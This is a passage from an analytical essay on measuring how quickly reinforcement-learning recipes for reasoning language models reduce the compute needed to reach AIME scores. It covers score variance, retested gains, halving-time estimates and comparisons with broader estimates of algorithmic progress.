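Scores also vary widely between runs of the same model. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the range between runs, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered problems cannot exceed about 9 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, which would reduce a standard deviation of 6 points to a standard error of about 2.

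Averaging over seeds doesn't remove score differences caused by the test setup. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the responses are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Switching between two evaluation programs didn't change one model's score but lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%.

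### Which gains survived retesting

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one setup, averaging ten runs on each AIME exam. The table shows the scores before and after reinforcement learning:

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 |
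| Open-RS2 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7 → 31.3 | 22.3 → 22.7 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 14.0 | 0.0 → 4.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |

DeepScaleR and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained almost as much on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024. Oat-Zero-7B gained seven points on the 2024 exam and nothing on the 2025 one. Leaked problems could explain that gap, and so could choosing training settings by their AIME 2024 scores. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B was also the only model trained with reinforcement learning that consistently beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of its starting model.

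Hochlehnert and colleagues say that FastCuRL's gain did not carry over significantly to 2025. That seems a little harsh, because the gain was 4.7 points with an error of about 2 points.

Open-RS, the $42 recipe, reportedly passed o1-preview's 44.6%. In the retest, its three models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, no better than the distilled starting model after accounting for chance. The recipe did not match o1-preview under these conditions, so it provides no figure for the compute needed to do so.

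Models fine-tuned on reasoning text held up better. OpenThinker-7B, for example, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the instruction-tuned model it started from.

### From errors in the score to errors in compute

*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found that accuracy in its zero-RL runs became hard to raise after several hundred steps. When accuracy rises this slowly, a small error in the measured score can greatly distort the estimate of how much compute is needed to reach it.

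The Tsinghua group's GRPO run gives a concrete case:

| Steps | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 |
| 300 | 27.1 |
| 450 | 28.3 |

Suppose the target is 27.1%, which the run reached at step 300. If all measured scores had been 2 points too high, the run would have appeared to reach the target at step 150, with half the compute. If they had been 1.2 points too low, it would have appeared to reach the target at step 450, with 50% more compute. For a target reached early in the run, when the score rose by about a point every 10 steps, a 2-point error would have changed the step count by only about 20.

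More generally, if the score rises by s points each time compute doubles, an error of e points changes the compute estimate by a factor of

2^(e/s)

Between steps 150 and 300, s was 2 points per doubling. When Yang and colleagues repeated JustRL's recipe, it still gained roughly 7 points per doubling in its later rounds.

| Error in the score | Compute error at 2 points per doubling | Compute error at 7 points per doubling |
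|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| One AIME problem (3.3 points) | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 points | 8 times | 1.8 times |

A 6-point error is realistic. Agentica reported 43.1% for DeepScaleR, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 37.0%.

Some curves are even flatter. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, its average score on two other tests rose from 37.3% after 5 passes through the data to 37.7% after 20. Quadrupling the compute added 0.4 points, about an eighth of what one AIME problem is worth.

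Reporting the best checkpoint's score biases the result upward. Suppose a model has stopped improving and a group tests it ten times during training, each time with an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points above the true score on average. A run can therefore appear to reach a target it never reached, or to reach it much earlier than it did.

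## What halving time the cases imply

The choice of unit can affect a halving time even more than errors in the scores can. The same pair of runs can give a halving time of three weeks when compute is measured in update steps and no halving when it is measured in responses.

### The cases in one table

The table groups the main runs by starting model. A dagger marks a figure that rests on an assumption. Most of the FLOP figures depend on an assumed mean response length, which is 4,000 tokens for the runs on Qwen2.5-32B and for Ring-Zero, 4,000 to 6,300 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for the 1.5B model and 12,500 for the 14B model. Scores are for AIME 2024 except in the two coding rows.

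| Recipe | Date | Starting model | Score | Steps | Responses | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 77.9 | 10,400 | 5.3 million | 101,000 (H800) | 10²² † |
| Ring-Zero, 104 billion | Jul 2026 | Own base model | 71.7 | 5,200 | 2.7 million † | – | 8 × 10²⁰ † |
| R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | Jan 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0 | Over 10,000 | Over 5.1 million | – | 6.6 × 10²¹ † |
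| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Mar 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 48.1 | 1,200 | 9.8 million | – | 2 × 10²² † |
| DAPO | Mar 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 50 | 5,000 | 2.6 million kept, 7.7 million generated † | – | 3.9 × 10²¹ † |
| VAPO, on reaching 50% | Apr 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 50 | 3,000 | 1.5 million † | – | 3.1 × 10²¹ † |
| MiniMax's CISPO test | Jun 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 50 † | 2,500 † | 1.3 million kept † | – | 2.0 × 10²¹ † |
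| SimpleRL-Zoo | Mar 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.0 | 100 | 820,000 † | 240 (H100) | – |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Mar 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.0 | – | – | 216 (A100) | 5 × 10¹⁹ † |
| DeepScaleR | Feb 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.1 | 1,750 | 2.5 million | 3,800 (A100) | 1.9 × 10²⁰ † |
| FastCuRL-Preview | Mar 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.1 | 860 | 1.2 million | – | 0.9 × 10²⁰ † |
| JustRL, on reaching 40.2% | Nov 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.2 | 1,500 † | 3.1 million † | 4,000 (A800) † | 1.9 × 10²⁰ † |
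| DeepCoder | Apr 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.9 (LiveCodeBench) | 650 | 666,000 | 13,440 (H100) | 9 × 10²⁰ † |
| OAPL | Mar 2026 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Same as DeepCoder | – | 220,000 | – | 3 to 5 × 10²⁰ † |

A step is a single update for DeepSeek, DAPO, VAPO, CISPO and (probably) Ring-Zero, and a generation round for Open-Reasoner-Zero, SimpleRL-Zoo and the recipes on the 1.5B model. JustRL's target is 40.2% because DeepScaleR scored that in JustRL's retest. MiniMax-M1, Olmo 3 and INTELLECT-3 are missing because their starting models had probably passed 47% before reinforcement learning.

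### The short halving times of early 2025

DeepSeek published its 32-billion-parameter run on 20 January 2025. DAPO followed 56 days later with half the update steps, so the halving time T is 56 days when measured in steps. In FLOP, the ratio of old to new is 6.6/3.9 = 1.7, or 0.76 halvings, so T is 74 days. DAPO probably generated more responses than DeepSeek did, so there is no halving time when measured in responses.

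Open-Reasoner-Zero took 1,200 steps, compared with DeepSeek's 10,000. That is a ratio of 8.3, or 3.1 halvings, in about 70 days, so the halving time T is 23 days. The project's first write-up claimed a thirtieth of the steps after about a month, which gives a T of 30/4.9, or six days. Counted in responses, however, the ratio is 5.1/9.8 = 0.52. Its logarithm is negative, so the formula gives −74 days, meaning that the number of responses doubled in a little over 70 days.

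DeepScaleR came out 21 days after DeepSeek-R1, with a claimed 18.42-fold saving:

ln 18.42 / ln 2 = 4.2 halvings, and 21/4.2 = 5 days

A five-day halving time could not hold for a year, because 73 halvings would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 10²². R1-Zero took roughly 10²² FLOP, so repeating it in January 2026 would have taken about one operation. DAPO's eight-week halving time is less extreme, but it still implies a 90-fold reduction every year.

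These ratios mostly came from changes that a group can make only once. Open-Reasoner-Zero put 16 times as many responses into each update as DeepSeek had. Repeating this increase would soon put the whole run into one update, without saving any compute. DeepScaleR began with a distilled model and an 8,000-token limit instead of 32,000. Another fourfold cut, to 2,000 tokens, would leave most responses unfinished. DeepScaleR's baseline was also a 70,000-hour run that never took place.

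DeepSeek's 32B run is also an easy baseline to beat, because it may have reached 47% well before it ended.

Using publication dates also adds error, since a group may finish a run long before publishing it. If DeepSeek had finished R1-Zero two months before January 20, the gap to DeepScaleR would be 81 days and T would be 19 days instead of five.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, argues more generally that engineers can save a lot by tuning software to a particular set of chips, but that these savings are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. The GPUs that updated Olmo 3's parameters were idle 75% of the time, so removing all of that idle time would reduce the GPU time needed by at most a factor of four, or two halvings.

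A compute gap between DeepSeek and ByteDance could also come more from differences between the developers than from progress over time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need for a given capability, while improvements shared by all developers reduced that compute by a factor of 7.5 over the period studied. Those figures cover language models in general, not reinforcement-learning recipes in particular.

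### Longer gaps and controlled comparisons

The next table leaves out comparisons with DeepSeek's first runs. In each row, both recipes used the same starting model.

| Comparison | Gap | Unit | Old ÷ new | Halvings | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO to VAPO | 4 weeks | FLOP † | 1.25 | 0.3 | 3 months |
| DAPO to CISPO, MiniMax's test | 3 months | Steps | 2 | 1 | 3 months |
| DAPO's loss to CISPO, ScaleRL's test | 3 months | GPU-hours † | 1.16 | 0.2 | 14 months |
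| DeepScaleR to FastCuRL | 3 to 7 weeks | Responses | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3 to 7 weeks |
| DeepScaleR to JustRL | 9 months | GPU-hours † | 0.95 to 2.4 | 0 to 1.3 | 7 months to none |
| DeepCoder to OAPL | 11 months | Responses | 3 | 1.6 | 7 months |
| DeepCoder to OAPL, two passes per response | 11 months | FLOP † | 1.7 | 0.8 | 14 months |

The range for JustRL comes from uncertainty about its training curve. The estimate of 4,000 GPU-hours assumes that the score rose linearly, and it implies no fall in compute. If the score rose with the square root of the number of rounds, JustRL reached 40.2% at about round 890, after 2,300 GPU-hours, and the halving time is 13 months. If the 47.5% measured at round 2,600 was also 4 points too low, JustRL reached 40.2% at round 590, and the halving time falls to seven months.

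FastCuRL's halving time is very short only if the measurement ends in March 2025. Of the later recipes on that model, none with a known response count reached 43% with fewer responses. If the measurement runs from February to November, the same single halving takes nine months.

The two CISPO rows cover the same change, but their results differ by a factor of almost five, probably because CISPO's benefits overlap with those of ScaleRL's other improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar overlap in pre-training. Multiplying the savings measured separately for each change gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together saved a factor of only 7.9.

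Multiplying the savings from different papers therefore overstates progress, especially when the papers share an old baseline. If two methods each halve the training steps of standard GRPO, that doesn't show that combining them would cut the steps to a quarter. *BoT-GRPO* (October 2026) reports one such saving, converging on AIME in roughly half of GRPO's steps. On Qwen2.5-3B it scored 9.6% against GRPO's 6.6%, a difference of less than one problem.

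Across gaps of nine months or more, the cases imply anything from no decline in compute to a halving every seven months, or a factor of 3.3 a year. The decline looks faster in the first half of 2025. The estimate falls from 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP for DeepSeek's 32B run to 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP for MiniMax's CISPO test five months later, a halving time of just under three months. If nobody has improved on MiniMax's result since, the average halving time from DeepSeek's run to December 2026 is 13 months.

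Even these figures probably lean towards fast progress, because a group whose recipe saves nothing has less reason to publish it.

The implied halving time varies widely when the recipes being compared start from different models. Ring-Zero's smaller model matched R1-Zero's originally reported score of about 71% with roughly an eighth of the compute. It did so 18 months later, which implies a halving time of six months. Olmo 3.1 used 140,000 GPU-hours and DeepSeek-R1 used 147,000, and both scored about 80%, which implies a halving time of more than a decade.

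### Rates for AI training more widely

Other estimates draw on many more models but measure different things. The usual source for pre-training is a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a reduction of roughly threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, also from a 2024 study.

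The pre-training estimate holds performance fixed and excludes reinforcement learning. Its lead author, Anson Ho, wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that his method has a serious weakness, because it assumes all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

A much higher figure comes from Aaron Scher's December 2025 analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each score level on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher took the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line through their compute over time. The median line falls 16-fold a year, a halving time of 2.9 months, and a weighted average falls about 60-fold, a halving time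 of 2 months.

The individual lines range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. In the comments on the full post, one reader suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. Scher removed both and got 16 and 44, so the median held up. The same reader raised other problems that are harder to test. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, test questions may leak into training data, and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. The reader still thought 3 times a year was too low.

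Training compute figures for distilled models also usually leave out the teacher's compute, as DeepScaleR's did, which makes progress look faster. Leaving it out may be reasonable for Scher's purpose, which was explicitly to measure how quickly others can catch up with a known capability. His figures only partly include post-training compute, because few developers publish it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) excluded distilled models from their analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and used three families of Llama models to estimate how much that score rises with compute. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 6 each year. The range is 1 to 50, mainly because the estimated effect of compute differs so much between the Llama families. In February 2026, Ho's best guess,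 with all post-training included, was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

Experiments that retrain old recipes give slower rates. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) paired model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year. Better data accounted for a factor of 12.0 over the whole period and better model designs for a factor of 3.7. The experiment excluded reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models.

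| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Saving per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | Performance after pre-training | About 3 times | 8.4 months |
| Scher, 2023 to 2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 2.9 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6 times (1 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | Capability, all training counted | 10 times (2 to 50) | 3.6 months |
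| Patel and Han, 2019 to 2025 | Ten easy benchmarks, small models | 1.57 times | 18 months |
| Open reinforcement-learning recipes, gaps of nine months or more | One test score and one starting model | 1 to 3.3 times | 7 months to none |

The halving times implied by the open recipes overlap with the slower estimates. This is roughly as expected, because holding the starting model fixed excludes gains from better pre-training data, which Scher's method includes. A newer starting model also lets a group reach an old target with less reinforcement learning, but that saving comes from pre-training.

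### The one-off gain from reasoning training

Epoch AI has also estimated the gain from reasoning training when it was first introduced. Its researchers fitted a curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed in pre-training to match o1. It would have needed about 9 times as much on GPQA Diamond. Across several models and tests the estimate was around 10 times, with individual estimates for Anthropic's Claude models ranging from 1 to 100.

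This is a single jump from models without reasoning training to models with it. Dividing it by the months between GPT-4o and o1 would not give a rate that could continue, because reasoning training can only be introduced once. It also compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, so it has no bearing on whether DAPO is more efficient than GRPO.

The estimate holds the score fixed but lets response length vary. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Epoch AI attributes about half of the Claude gain to the training and half to the longer responses. The pairing of models is also partly guesswork, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked.

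### Ord and Epoch AI on the returns to more compute

A halving time doesn't show how much a bigger run would gain, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks the answer is very little.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* starts from two charts OpenAI released with o1. In one, using 100 times as much compute per answer raises the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raises it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training compute. A later chart for o1 and o3 shows much the same slope, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as training compute increases 10,000-fold.

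Ord argues that companies could accept these poor returns only because they began with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected the period of small increases to end after reinforcement learning grew by another factor of 10 or 100 beyond GPT-5.

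Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence is limited, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and Ord's slopes rest on few data points. Better algorithms can also change the slope, and Epoch AI cites ScaleRL's curve, which is more than twice as steep as GRPO's on comparable tests. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to save compute when reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, so efficiency has probably improved considerably since o1 and o3, largely through better and more varied training tasks.

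(Epoch AI also disputes that the cost of long answers will last. It estimates that the price of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's models needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December.)

The open recipes partly support Ord's view of the returns within a single recipe. OpenAI's o1 chart implies a gain of 5 points per doubling of training compute. JustRL gained about 7 points per doubling in its later rounds, and the Tsinghua group's GRPO run, measured on a different test, gained 2. ProRL's last 535 steps barely raised its score. ScaleRL's curves also level off, so returns near the ceiling are lower than Ord's straight line suggests.

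The open recipes support Epoch AI's view that a better recipe can change the curve. DAPO took ByteDance's model from 30% to 50%, and ScaleRL reached scores that the GRPO run never did. But the twofold difference in slope is weaker evidence of continuing progress than it looks, because the GRPO run became unstable, and fixing an unstable recipe is a one-time improvement. Putting DAPO's loss back into the finished ScaleRL recipe made the curve only slightly less steep.

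The two positions are compatible because one concerns how scores rise with compute when the algorithm is fixed, and the other concerns how better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given score. At 5 points per doubling, going from DeepSeek's 47% to its 78% would take about 75 times as much compute. With a halving time of seven months, better algorithms would take three and a half years to cut the compute needed by that factor. DeepSeek gained the same 31 points with about the same reinforcement-learning compute by starting from a stronger base model.

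Epoch AI's point about training tasks is the hardest to check. Most of the open recipes used fixed collections of mathematics or coding problems, so their results can't show how much improving the tasks would help.

### Whether small savings last at large scale

Most open recipes use far less compute than the runs that Ord and Epoch AI have in mind. A compute saving measured on a 1.5B model might grow, shrink or disappear in a run a thousand times larger.

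In pre-training, the most important savings grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute to reach the same performance in their smallest runs, and about a thirtieth in larger ones. They extrapolate that the original switch from the LSTM to the Transformer cut the compute needed about 350-fold at the scale used in 2023. Together, the other changes they tested saved less than a factor of 10 at small scale, and that saving stayed about the same as the models grew.

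They estimate that all the changes from 2012 to 2023 together reduced the training compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3,360. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of training text account for 88% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. The estimate extrapolates a long way from experiments with models of at most 29 million parameters, and modest changes to one fitted slope move the total anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold.

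A halving time depends on the baseline used to measure it. Suppose everyone adopts the Transformer in 2018 and then only builds larger models. Efficiency would stay flat relative to the first Transformers but improve every year relative to the LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. A reinforcement-learning recipe measured against 2024's GRPO could show the same false trend.

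The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed on whether savings carry over to a much higher target. In ScaleRL, the savings from short response limits and small batches disappeared at higher scores, while CISPO and 32-bit precision mattered more in longer runs. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL saved compute by starting training with short response limits, so their savings seem the least likely to carry over.

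Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, says reinforcement learning probably works better at scale. A model needs some correct responses to learn from, and small models stop improving at lower scores. But Forethought found no study that measures how the saving changes with compute. Such an experiment would be difficult because the result also depends on every earlier stage of training.

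### No direct estimate for reinforcement learning

Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of its research on the subject up to September 2026, has no estimate of how fast reinforcement learning is becoming more efficient. Ho's February 2026 review explains that developers have published too little post-training compute data to establish a trend. The review gives only one annual rate for post-training, a threefold gain taken from Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic calls this figure an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it. Gundlach and colleagues also leave reinforcement learning out of their study.
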